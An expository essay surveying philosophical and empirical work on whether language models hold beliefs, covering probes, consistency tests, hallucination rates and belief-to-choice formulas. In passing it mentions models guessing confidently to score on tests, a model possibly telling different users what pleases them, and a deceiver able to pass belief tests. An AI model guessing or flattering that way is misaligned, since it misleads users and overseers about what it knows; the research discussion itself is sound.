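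Uniformity requires that the same representation, read in the same way, work across different subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein include this condition partly because a probe trained on cities and numbers is most useful if it also reveals what a model believes about questions whose answers people don't know. A representation would fail if the activations that meant "true" for cities meant "false" for animals. Some evidence suggests that real models are not fully uniform. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found cases in which the direction that separated true from false statements differed between positive and negative sentences about cities. Still, uniformity seems the least necessary of the four conditions, because a model could store facts about pigs and prices in different ways and rely on both. Herrmann and Levinstein also say that better tools might change what counts as uniform.

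The last condition is that the model must rely on the representation when it works out what to write, because beliefs guide action. Researchers can test this by altering the activations so that a true claim is marked as false and checking whether the answers get worse. If a probe found a perfect record of which animals have wings, but erasing the record changed nothing that the model wrote, the record would fail this condition. Knowing what change to expect is harder. If researchers change a word from plural to singular inside the network, "is" should become more likely than "are". The effect of changing a belief is harder to predict, because an honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs about pigs but would say different things.

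### Representing the world and acting in it

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein treat inner representation and dispositions to act as separate questions. They are confident that language models have inner representations, and argue that the models meet each of five conditions drawn from different philosophical theories.

Researchers trained a model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. A probe could read from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%, so the activations carried information about the board. This alone doesn't show that the model used the information, because a powerful probe might have reconstructed the board from a bare record of the moves. But when researchers edited the activations to represent a different board, the model's choice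 of moves changed accordingly, which shows that the representation also affected what the model did.

The remaining conditions concern reasoning, structure and origin. A small network trained on clock arithmetic first memorized the examples, then found a general method that worked for new sums. After GPT-3, an early text-only model, was shown the numeric color codes for a few reds, it could work out the codes for blues. This suggests that its representations of colors are related to each other roughly as the colors are. As for origin, some philosophers hold that a representation must come from a process of selection, as an eye does, and Goldstein and Levinstein think that training counts as such a process.

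They are less sure about action. Early chatbots did adapt in games such as the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can refuse. ChatGPT running on GPT-3 offered more as proposer after playing the other role. Coding agents give stronger evidence, because they make a plan, write code, run tests and revise the plan when a test fails. It is natural to say such an agent believes a certain file contains an error. But its user sets its goals, it may keep no memory after the session, and several rounds of training and instructions favor conflicting behavior.

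Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability perhaps the most serious problem, because a small change in wording can change what a model says. In reply, they suggest that each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs, or that a single agent might have steady beliefs but say different things to please different users.

If each conversation has its own agent, as the first reply claims, then no agent has contradicted itself about pigs, but a belief expressed in one conversation is no evidence of what is believed in the next. The second reply could be used to explain away any answer unless there is independent evidence of what the model is trying to do.

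Goldstein and Levinstein also answer an argument from the philosopher Grace Helton, who holds that people believe something only if they are able to give it up when the evidence turns strongly against it. Using a model doesn't ordinarily change the numbers in its network, but the model can still take account of new information within a conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that even if Helton is right, a model could have beliefs that last for one conversation. The stored information behind those beliefs might not qualify.

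They conclude that models represent the world, but leave open whether models have beliefs. They expect representationalists to settle that question more easily than interpretationists, because researchers can see everything inside a network.

### Why an inner representation is not enough

Even complete access to a model's internals might be of limited help in identifying beliefs. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that probes can't tell belief from acceptance, which means treating a claim as good enough to act on without necessarily believing it. For example, a climber may treat an old rope as unsafe without believing that it is. Both states affect what someone does, and both can be fairly coherent and apply to many subjects. But acceptance changes with what is at stake, while belief should change only with the evidence. The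 climber might use the same rope to tie up a parcel. To tell the two states apart, researchers have to vary the stakes and the evidence and observe what happens.

A probe tested in only one kind of situation would also miss fragmented belief, in which different situations bring out different beliefs. Friedman and Duede borrow a comparison from neuroscience, saying that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather by itself. They propose starting with behavior and varying the instructions, the wording, the available tools and how much of the conversation the model is given.

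Their objection counts against treating a successful probe as proof of belief. It counts less against Herrmann and Levinstein, whose condition of use already requires the state to affect behavior. But researchers have usually tested that effect on narrow tasks, such as labeling sentences true or false. Behavior alone isn't proof of belief either, since a model with no view about pigs could learn to say "no" to every question about them. It seems best to test behavior in varied situations and examine the network at the same time.

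### A separate concept of knowledge for models

Another response is to stop fitting models into concepts designed for people. The philosopher L. A. Paul has proposed a distinct concept of language model knowledge. People could then still say that a model knows that pigs have no wings without implying that it believes this as a person does. Such a concept would need its own conditions, or it would apply to the dictionary too. It would also have to explain what goes wrong when a model says the opposite of what it knows.

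Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, instead uses an existing concept, arguing that models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it. Roughly, speakers tacitly know a rule if a single inner structure causes them to follow it in all the cases it covers, whether or not they can state it. English speakers may tacitly know the rule for forming plurals. A model might tacitly know that farm mammals lack wings if a single structure in the network produced its answers about pigs, cows and goats. A dictionary lacks such knowledge because its entries on these animals are separate. Tacit knowledge may still fall short of belief, since the structure could produce the answers without affecting anything else the model does.

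### Ninety-eight denials in a hundred

Suppose someone asks a model "Do pigs have wings?" in 100 fresh conversations at temperature 1, and it says "no" 98 times and "yes" twice. None of the accounts requires a perfect record, and people misspeak too. The accounts differ on how much the 98 denials show and what to examine next.

| Account | What the 98 denials show | What to find out next |
|---|---|---|
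| Representationalism | Some inner state favors "no", but it could be a habit of answering rather than a representation of pigs | Whether activations mark the claim as false, and whether changing the mark changes the answers |
| Dispositionalism | The model nearly always has one of the relevant dispositions | Whether it also draws conclusions from the claim and acts on it; if it does so only sometimes, it may half believe it |
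| Interpretationism | Assuming the belief predicts 98 answers, but so does assuming that the model likes to say "no" | Whether the same belief predicts what the model does in other tasks |
| Truth as the standard of correctness | Nothing about whether the state is supposed to be true | Whether the developers trained the model to be truthful |
| Degree of belief, as Hofweber and colleagues define it | A degree of belief of about 2% that pigs have wings | Whether asking if pigs lack wings gives about 98% |
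| Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions | The answers are accurate, but the conditions apply to a representation inside the model | Whether a representation of truth handles "not", works for other subjects and affects the output |
| Tacit knowledge, as Budding applies it | A regular pattern that may have a single cause | Whether the same structure produces the answers about cows and goats |

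## What simple mistakes show

A model might deny that pigs have wings in 98 conversations out of 100 and get it wrong in the other two. Critics often treat such mistakes as the most revealing thing about a model, because it is hard to see how anything that knew what a pig was could make them. Early language models made many of them, and some researchers took this as a sign that the models had no beliefs about the world, or at best very confused ones.

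### Wings for every animal

In *Word meaning in minds and machines*, Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy of New York University ran the test in which BERT ranked "wings" first for all 19 animals. BERT learned by filling gaps in sentences, so they tested it the same way, giving it "A wolf has ___" and "Wolves have ___" and checking whether "legs", "fins" or "wings" had the highest probability. They did the same with GPT-2. A second test, on 31 animals, used sentences such as "A squirrel is a ___", with the options "bird", "insect", "mammal" and "fish".

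| Share of correct answers | Blind guessing | BERT, singular | BERT, plural | GPT-2, singular | GPT-2, plural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body parts (19 animals) | 33% | 0% | 42.1% | 47.3% | 36.8% |
| Category (31 animals) | 25% | 54.8% | 77.4% | 83.9% | 77.4% |

In the category test, BERT's answers for singular and plural nouns disagreed 51.6% of the time, and GPT-2's disagreed 35.5% of the time. BERT classified "squirrels" and "horses" as mammals, for example, but "a squirrel" and "a horse" as birds.

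Changing a single conjunction could change BERT's predictions. After "Sharks are fish but dolphins are", it gave "mammals" a probability of 2.7%, "birds" 1.3% and "fish" 1.0%. When "but" was replaced with "and", "birds" rose to 14%, while "mammals" got only 3.1%. After "A dolphin is a", the most likely of the three was "fish". Lake and Murphy concluded that BERT had some idea of what dolphins are, but that its answers depended too much on the wording for it to count as having general knowledge.

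The category test supports that conclusion fairly well, but the 0% for body parts is harder to interpret. Blind guessing would get about a third of the answers right, so a score of zero is better evidence of a fixed preference for one word than of false information about wolves. The test also contained no winged animals for comparison, because birds and flying insects have legs too. Perhaps "wings" is a more likely ending than "legs" for a short sentence about an animal, since writers seldom mention that an animal has legs.

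A more informative test would have been whether "wings" was more likely after "An eagle has" than after "A wolf has". Lake and Murphy made this kind of comparison elsewhere in the paper, testing whether GPT-2 rated "lose money" as a more likely ending for "Empty stores" than for "Crowded stores". The test might not have made the models look better, since GPT-2 matched people's judgments on only 7 of 15 such phrases.

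The probabilities were also very small. In the first dolphin sentence, the three categories together got about 5%, and the rest went to words left out of the comparison. So BERT might not have produced any of the three if every word had been allowed.

### Marcus and Alexander on GPT-3

In January 2020, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published a list of GPT-2's failures. One prompt put two trophies on a table and added another, and GPT-2 made the total five. Later that year, Marcus and Ernest Davis did the same for GPT-3. In one of their stories, someone thirsty pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell it because of a cold, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 suggested sawing the door in half.

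Marcus thought GPT-3 continued the juice story as a story about poison because it sounded like one, without knowing what grape juice was. On this view, a system with a working model of the world would know that grape juice is harmless, however ominous the story sounded.

The blogger Scott Alexander disagreed. In *My Bet* (2022), he gave a newer version of GPT-3 prompts that earlier models had failed. It got five to seven right out of nine that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strict the marking is, and 4.5 out of six that the original GPT-3 had failed. Alexander also tried similar prompts, in case OpenAI had trained the model on the published ones, and found no sign of that. But he accepted that fixing particular failures doesn't prove intelligence, since a programmer could fix every specific complaint about ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, without making it intelligent.

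Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, agreed that the newer models gave more correct answers. He attributed this to larger collections of text and saw no reason to think that the underlying problem, "a lack of cognitive models of the world", had gone away. He also quoted Davis, who pointed out that Alexander had retested only the prompts that the old version got wrong, which makes improvement look larger than it is. If a model answers each question correctly 60% of the time, retesting only its failures will raise its score on them from 0% to about 60%, even if the model hasn't changed. When Davis reran the full set of GPT-3 questions, the gain was much smaller, and some answers had become worse.

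Alexander's main argument was that if each larger model makes fewer mistakes, one model's mistakes are weak evidence of what a much larger one will be able to do. GPT-2 had roughly a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and GPT-3 had over a hundred times as many and did noticeably better. Alexander also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right against GPT-3's 63%. Five-year-olds aren't missing a part of the brain that adults have, so Alexander doubted that scores like these could reveal a missing faculty. He suspected that people build their own models of the world out of simpler pattern-matching, but thought the chance of this was only about 50%.

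One child's answers to a short list of questions can't show much about how GPT-3 worked. Two test-takers can get similar scores for different reasons, and a child who has never heard of a table saw is in a different position from a network that has processed thousands of descriptions of them. But if getting a third of these questions wrong showed that GPT-3 had no model of the world, it would show the same about the child.

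Marcus replied that the general weakness mattered more than any particular prompt. This is reasonable, but it makes his claim hard to test, because someone can always look for a new prompt that fails. Marcus did offer a bet that he and Davis would find plenty of failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander turned it down because he expected them to succeed.

### Competence and performance

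Both men were using what a model did to argue about what it can do. In the 1960s, the linguist Noam Chomsky made a similar distinction between competence, what speakers know about their language, and performance, how they use it on a particular occasion. Tired or distracted people produce ungrammatical sentences without forgetting any grammar. Psychologists apply the distinction more widely. A child who writes that 7 × 8 is 54 may never have learned the answer, or may have learned it and slipped. Correct answers are ambiguous too, because a student can memorize an answer sheet without being able to multiply.

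We can often tell the two apart by making the task easier without giving away the answer. If the child gets it right when given more time, the first answer was probably a slip. Some of Alexander's rewordings work in this way. One of Marcus's prompts describes someone who leaves their keys in a pub, goes home, and then says "My keys are now". GPT-3 continued with "in my purse". People who say "now" in such a sentence usually mean that something has moved, so this isn't a bad way to continue a story. When Alexander rewrote the prompt as a plain question about keys left on a table in a bar, the model answered that they were on the table. It had enough information to answer, but the original prompt didn't make clear that there was a question. (This was the second rewording that he tried. After the first, the model said that the keys would be gone by morning.)

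Counting letters is a more recent example. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is one, but in ten attempts it answered two or three, and other chatbots gave answers as high as seven. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, counted reliably by spelling the word letter by letter in its written reasoning before answering. The network receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", which don't show their letters, and an immediate answer has to be based on those chunks. Both models presumably learned from similar text, so a gap in the training text is unlikely to explain the error. DeepSeek-V3 could probably have spelled the word if asked, but it didn't use that ability to count.

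The distinction is less clear for models than for people. We have a fair idea of what interferes with human performance, such as fatigue and limited memory. Random sampling and having to answer immediately are plausible equivalents for a model. But if a person said that squirrels are mammals and that a squirrel is a bird, we would doubt that they understood "mammal" at all, rather than assume they were tired. It seems fair to excuse a model for an occasional mistake caused by random sampling, but much less so for one that it makes whenever a noun is singular. Systematic tests of consistency can measure how often models make such mistakes.

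### Stored facts that models fail to recall

The trophy and grape juice examples are no longer useful tests because they are too easy for current models. Alexander was right that larger models of the same general type would handle them correctly, although developers have also added a lot of training in answering questions and reasoning.

Researchers also test models differently now, which explains part of the improvement. *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction* (2026) covers models from BERT to GPT-4, using statements such as "airplanes have wings". For BERT and GPT-2, the researchers could only measure how similar the internal representations of "airplanes" and "have wings" were. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same instructions as human participants, asking them to rate each statement from −3 (definitely false) to 3 (definitely true). BERT could not have followed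 such instructions, so some of its poor record may reflect how it was tested rather than what it had learned.

New simple mistakes have replaced the old ones. Marcus guessed in 2022 that making GPT-4 fail might take a prompt of three paragraphs instead of one. The car wash question is shorter than that, and many 2026 models got it wrong, probably because they failed to apply a fact they had.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured how often this happens with ordinary facts. They wrote ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and collected over four million responses from 13 models. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact and had it complete the sentence or answer a question. They counted the fact as stored if most responses to either task were correct. To count as knowing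 the fact, the model had to get most responses right on each of four questions asked without that text, two in the original direction and two reversed. For instance, a model may be able to say where the band Oasis played its first gig, but not which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 25–33% of them when they had to answer immediately. When they could reason first, models recalled 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. Calderon and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. Models also did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer, but not when they could pick it from a list.

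Some of this gap is unavoidable because a fact counts as stored after one success but as known only after four. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each of the four questions would fail at least one for 34% of the facts. The effect of reasoning is better evidence because reasoning adds no outside information. It could produce some lucky guesses, but Calderon and colleagues chose facts that are hard to guess.

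### Common facts and obscure ones

Models make most of their factual mistakes on obscure subjects. In Calderon and colleagues' WikiProfile test, the leading models had stored rare facts nearly as often as popular ones, but their recall of rare facts was often more than 25 percentage points lower.

Models never learned some other obscure facts, often because these facts, like birthdays, follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues compare this with sorting photographs of pets. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no program could learn to work out a pet's birthday from its photograph, however many examples it had.

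Their proof turns writing into a yes-or-no problem. Imagine a list in which half the statements are true and half are random errors, and use the model to sort them by counting a statement as true if the model gives it a high enough probability. Then

e ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

Here e is the share of errors in what the pretrained model writes, and m is the share of statements it wrongly sorts as true or false. V and E are the numbers of possible true and false statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, which is usually small after pretraining. A birthday has one true date and 364 false ones, so V/E is tiny. If the model can't tell true dates from false ones at all, m is close to one half, and nearly every date it writes will be wrong.

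Whether an animal has wings is much easier to learn. Birds have them and mammals other than bats don't, so a good model should sort such statements almost perfectly. With m close to zero, the formula doesn't imply any errors.

A model that lacks a fact often guesses anyway, since most tests give no credit for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Guessing then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, and a blind guess at a birthday loses almost that much on average.

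Two OpenAI models show how much the willingness to guess matters. On SimpleQA, a test of short and mostly obscure factual questions, Kalai and colleagues give these results:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The second model gave far fewer wrong answers than o4-mini but also got slightly fewer questions right, so wrong answers alone are a misleading measure of how much each model knew. A person who writes down a date in an exam because blanks score nothing doesn't necessarily believe it, and o4-mini's extra wrong answers are similarly poor evidence of false beliefs.

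Current models still guess a lot when questions are hard enough. Jackson, Keating and colleagues' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) tested models on 6,000 questions that only an expert should be able to answer, such as the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The models were told that it was better not to answer than to be wrong. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and about 49% wrongly. Its "hallucination rate", the share of the questions it didn't get right that it answered wrongly, was 81%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gave rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol on a slightly revised version of the test. We can learn almost nothing from these figures about how models answer simple questions, such as those about pigs, because Jackson and colleagues deliberately picked questions that leading models found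 difficult.

Developers can reduce guessing without teaching a model any new facts. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model to answer questions when it knew the answer and decline when it didn't. The developers sampled 16 answers to each candidate question to choose which ones to use, and this training made up only about 3% of one stage. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training a small model to judge its own confidence using only mathematics problems. Its judgments also improved on the factual questions in SimpleQA, although it still got very few of them right. Knowing a fact and recognizing whether one knows it seem to be partly separate abilities in a model.

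The tone of an answer is little help in spotting a guess. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models expressed doubt more often when they were wrong (24.7% of answers) than when they were right (11.1%), but 40.2% of the answers that expressed no doubt were still wrong.

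## Whether answers and choices fit one belief

A single answer reveals little about what a model believes, however confident it sounds, so it helps to compare many answers that ought to fit together. Someone who believes that pigs have no wings will say so however the question is worded, and won't bet on finding a winged pig. Researchers have tested whether language models' answers stay the same when a question is reworded and whether the models' choices match their answers, first with small models, which mostly did badly, and later with much more capable ones.

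### Early tests of consistency

In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021), Peter Hase and colleagues ran several such tests on models with about 100 million parameters, roughly a tenth as many as GPT-2. The models had been trained further to answer questions or label statements as true or false.

They first measured how often a model gave the same answer to two paraphrases of a question, such as "Player Ali Kanaan plays for what team?" and "What team is Ali Kanaan associated with?" The models' answers matched for 69.5% of pairs. The figure was 91.8% when the first answer was right and 61.4% when it was wrong, so nearly all the disagreement was in pairs where the first answer was wrong.

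On a second set of facts, agreement was only 25.8%. This figure slightly understates the models' consistency, because some of the questions had several right answers. One asked which award Mary Good had received, and both the Garvan-Olin Medal and the Arkansas Women's Hall of Fame were correct. A model that gave the first answer to one wording of the question and the second to another would have counted as inconsistent.

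The next test was about what a claim entails. For example, if a viper is a vertebrate, then it has a brain. When the models got the first kind of statement right, they also got the second right 85.6% of the time. By the same rule, anyone who denies that vipers have brains should also deny that they are vertebrates, but the models made this kind of inference only 16.5% of the time.

The two rules are logically equivalent, since a model can break either one only by accepting the first statement and rejecting the second. The scores are far apart because they measure the same mistakes against different totals. In an invented example, a model accepts the first statement in 970 of 1,000 pairs and draws the right conclusion in 830 of them, or 85.6%, which leaves 140 mistakes. If it rejects both statements in 28 of the other 30 pairs, it has rejected the second statement 168 times, and its backward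 score is 28 out of 168, or 16.7%. The low score therefore means that when a model rejected the second statement, it had usually accepted the first.

Beliefs about unrelated facts should also be independent of each other. Someone who changes their mind about Mary Good's awards has no reason to change it about where she studied. Hase and colleagues tested this by altering a model so that it gave a different answer to one question, then repeating an unrelated question about the same person. Only 41% to 48% of the unrelated answers stayed the same, depending on how they altered the model. They concluded that models of this size had belief-like qualities only to a limited extent, and added that being a belief is a matter of degree.

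Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, tested later models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, on statements from the same collection. They first removed 593 of 1,289 items as flawed, including one that labeled "A flower is a plant" as never true. The later models followed the rule forwards in 73% to 89% of cases and backwards in 79% to 90%. Better models explain only part of the jump from 16.5%. The remaining items included pairs of false statements, such as that a bird is a woody plant and that a blackbird is one, and a model can pass the backward test on these just by knowing that both are false.

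### Twenty answers to the same question

Models can also give conflicting answers without having incoherent beliefs, because a question is ambiguous or because they have no preference between the options. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) tried to rule out both explanations. They wrote 175 short, clear questions that either had high stakes or had an obviously good answer, and sampled 20 answers to each. A second model then grouped the answers by position, separating two answers if nobody could sincerely hold both.

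They measured the spread of positions by its entropy:

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers in group k. Raising e to the power H gives an effective number of positions, which is 1 if all the answers agree and 2 if they split evenly between two positions. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06. All 20 answers took the same position on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model.

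Models fine-tuned on a narrow bad habit did much worse. GPT-4.1 described itself consistently 20 times out of 20, but a version trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible accounts of who it was. Some of these models had also become worse at arithmetic, so general damage may explain part of the incoherence.

Graham and colleagues designed the test to catch only glaring incoherence, and they don't claim that the best models are coherent. The test can easily miss rare mistakes. A model that says pigs have wings in 2% of conversations has about a 67% chance of giving 20 correct answers in a row.

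### Models judging their own answers

Researchers can also show a model its own answer and ask whether it is true. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), using models of up to 52 billion parameters. The model first answered a question, such as who the first president of the United States was. It then saw the question and its proposed answer in a new prompt and had to choose between "(A) True" and "(B) False". The researchers treated the probability it gave to "(A)" as its confidence in the answer.

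Without examples, the models were poor at judging whether their own answers were correct, and their confidence in a typical answer was close to 50%. They improved when the prompt included 20 worked examples, and on short questions they improved further when it also included several of their other attempts. Answers that the largest model rated above 50% were then much more likely to be correct than its answers in general. It seems to have had information about which answers were right that it didn't use when answering.

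The question format mattered a lot. Replacing one option in a multiple-choice test with "none of the above" made the models less accurate and their probabilities less reliable, because they tended not to choose it. Training the models as assistants also distorted their probabilities, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict whether they could answer a question before proposing an answer. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the model on how many were right. They then took pairs of new questions, one the model could usually answer and one it couldn't, and checked which got the higher prediction. The model ranked 86% of the trivia pairs correctly, where guessing would get 50%. It ranked 93% correctly on arithmetic, which this training had not covered, but only 61% on guessing the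 missing last word of a passage.

A model could predict its own success well by learning which questions are hard for everyone. To check for this, researchers compared two models of similar ability that had been trained on different text. Each model was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, so the predictions were at least partly about the model itself.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's confidence affects what it does. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it gave to the answer it chose. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, declining to answer. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, mostly those on which its confidence had been low. It was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about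 77%. Confidence predicted whether it declined far better than the question's difficulty or topic did. The model's verbal rating of its certainty, collected separately, also helped to predict this.

Kumaran and colleagues also altered the activations of a Gemma model to make it more or less confident. It declined 66.5% of questions at the low-confidence extreme and 7.0% at the high-confidence extreme. This is good evidence that something inside the network controls whether Gemma declines, but weaker evidence that it is confidence in the answer. They built the alteration by comparing cases in which Gemma strongly favored answering over declining with cases in which it favored answering only slightly, so the alteration may have acted partly on the inclination to decline itself.

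### What a stated probability leaves out

A model that calls something 30% likely should also act as if it were 30% likely. But actions also depend on preferences, so one doctor may treat a patient with a 30% chance of illness while another waits. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents two tests that require no assumptions about the model's preferences.

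Suppose a doctor gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of being ill but treats only some of them, and the treated patients turn out to be ill much more often than the others. The doctor evidently had information that the 30% didn't include. If the stated probability included everything the doctor knew about the illness, also knowing who was treated would not help predict who was ill. The other test requires choices to shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises.

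Yamin and colleagues asked four models for probabilities and, in separate conversations, for decisions on four kinds of medical case. Every combination of model and kind of case failed the first test. The failures were small for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Knowing the model's decision reduced the error in predicting the illness by about 5% or 6% on average for these two, compared with 15% for a smaller Llama model. Only one of the 16 combinations, the Llama model on children's fevers, clearly failed the second test.

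Passing both tests would show only that a nearly rational agent who believed the model's stated probability could have made the same choices. It wouldn't prove that the model believes that probability, because a clever enough deceiver could also pass.

These tests don't measure whether a model's probabilities obey the laws of probability. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that they often don't, and that the models' errors resemble human ones. In the medical study, the models that did well on decisions did not necessarily follow these laws well. People, too, can be guided by beliefs when the probabilities they assign are inconsistent.

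### Sixteen answers from one number

Bryan Wilder, who worked on the medical study, extended the idea with the economist Alex Smolin in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They supposed that each case has a hidden number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, and that every answer the model gives, including the probability it states, is a noisy reflection of z. If the model acts as if it had a single belief about the case, an estimate of z from some of its answers should predict the others.

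They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, in three areas, with 500 cases in each. In the first area, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players with hidden roles argue about whom to vote out, and judged whether a certain player was a werewolf. In the third, it read about a social science experiment and forecast which of two groups would have the higher average result. The model answered 16 different prompts about every case:

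| Kind of prompt | Number | Example for kidney disease |
|---|---|---|
| Probability as a number | 1 | Estimate the probability that the patient has the disease |
| Choice from five descriptions or ranges | 2 | Choose between "very unlikely" and "very likely", with three steps between |
| Plain decision | 1 | Decide whether to screen the patient |
| Decision with a stated threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 20% |
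| Bet | 4 | Win 4 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not |
| Decision with stated costs | 4 | Missing a case is 4 times as bad as screening a healthy patient |

The last three examples present the same choice in different ways. Someone who only wants the best average result would screen the patient or take the bet whenever the probability is above 20%. Smolin and Wilder used four such sets, with thresholds of 5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%.

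The formula that links belief to choice uses log odds. The log odds of a probability p are

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

This is 0 when p is one half, negative when p is lower and positive when it is higher. The version of the formula for decisions with a known threshold is then

logit(P) = α + β × [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

P is the chance that the model acts as if the claim were true, for example by screening the patient. τ is the threshold set by the instructions, α is a general leaning toward or against acting, and β measures how sharply the model's choices change around the threshold. If α is 0 and z equals τ, the model is equally likely to act or not. With a large β, it almost always acts when z is a little above τ and almost never when z is a little below.

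In the main analysis, each kind of decision had its own α and β, and the formula did not include the stated threshold. This let Smolin and Wilder estimate where each model actually switched, whatever the instructions were.

The researchers estimated the constants from some of the cases and made predictions for others. For each new case, they calculated z using only the model's three probability judgments, then used z to predict the 13 decisions. They then did the reverse, predicting the judgments from the decisions.

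### How well the predictions worked

The concordance index is one way to score the predictions. It looks at pairs of patients in which the model chose to screen one but not the other, and is the share of pairs in which the screened patient had the higher predicted chance of being screened. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95.

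The other score, R², is the share of the variation in the answers that the predictions account for. It is 0% if the predictions are no better than always predicting the average answer, and 100% if they are perfect. The capable models scored between 60% and 90%, which is high given that the answers came from random sampling at temperature 1.

The weaker models did much worse on both measures, and scores broadly rose with a model's general ability. A weaker model was more likely to act when z was higher, but the link was loose. The strongest models nearly followed a rule of acting whenever z passed a fixed point.

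A flexible enough formula could fit almost any behavior after the fact, so the more demanding tests used situations the formula had not been fitted to. Smolin and Wilder estimated the constants from two of the three ways of presenting a choice, such as thresholds and costs, and then predicted decisions in the third, such as bets. They did the same with the three areas, estimating from two and predicting the third, and finally changed the presentation and the area together. For the most capable models, R² stayed at roughly 60% to 80%. Predictions worsened much more for weaker models. Neither a second hidden number for each case nor a more flexible curve noticeably improved the predictions.

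Weaker models' choices also depended on how the decision was presented. Many needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision about screening. In a person, this difference could reflect a reasonable dislike of risk. The strongest models showed hardly any such difference, and they came closest to switching at the threshold in their instructions.

For the best models, the 16 prompts were mostly unnecessary for measuring belief, because a single request for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. So asking a capable model how likely something is, in a neutral setting, yields a number that its choices mostly follow.

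### The formula applied to pigs

Suppose a model's degree of belief that pigs have wings is 0.02, and someone offers it a bet that wins two points if they do and loses one if they don't. The bet is worth taking only if the probability that they do is above 1/3, so the threshold τ is 1/3. Let α be 0 and β be 2.

The odds for z are 0.02 to 0.98, or 1 to 49, and the odds for the threshold are 1 to 2. Taking logarithms gives

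logit(P) = 2 × [ln(1/49) − ln(1/2)] ≈ −6.40

P = 1 / (1 + exp(6.40)) ≈ 0.0017

So the model has about a 0.17% chance of accepting the bet, which means acting as if pigs had wings. With β at 1, the chance would be 3.9%, because the model's choices would follow its belief less strictly. Suppose the bet wins 99 points instead of two. The threshold falls to 1%, and with β back at 2, the chance of accepting rises to about 80%. The model's belief hasn't changed, but the larger prize makes the bet attractive even to someone who thinks winged pigs are very unlikely.

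These numbers are only an illustration. Smolin and Wilder used uncertain cases rather than common facts, and nobody knows what α and β would be for questions about pigs. Testing common facts would also require a mixture of true and false claims, such as "eagles have wings" and "pigs have wings". If the test used only the claim about pigs, and a model denied it every time and refused every bet on it, there would be no variation for z to predict.

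### What a good fit shows

For an interpretationist, such successful predictions are close to direct evidence of belief, because they come from an account of what the model treats as likely and what its goals are, and they also hold for new kinds of choice.

A skeptic can accept every prediction and still deny that the model holds a belief, as Smolin and Wilder acknowledge. A hospital calculator could turn a patient's age and medical history into a risk score and use it to answer all 16 prompts. It would fit the formula perfectly, but few people would say that it believed anything about the patient. One reply is that the calculator can do only this, while the same language models handled kidney disease, Werewolf and survey experiments. That reply will convince people who think beliefs come from flexible reasoning about many subjects, but those who think belief requires a particular kind of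 inner state will want to look inside the network first.

The experiment could also detect only some kinds of belief. Each of the 16 prompts contained everything needed to judge the case, apart from general knowledge, and asked the model to reason before answering. The model could therefore have worked out a new estimate every time. The close fit shows that these estimates agreed with each other and that the choices followed them. It can't show that the model stored a belief about the patient between answers, because each answer came from a separate conversation.

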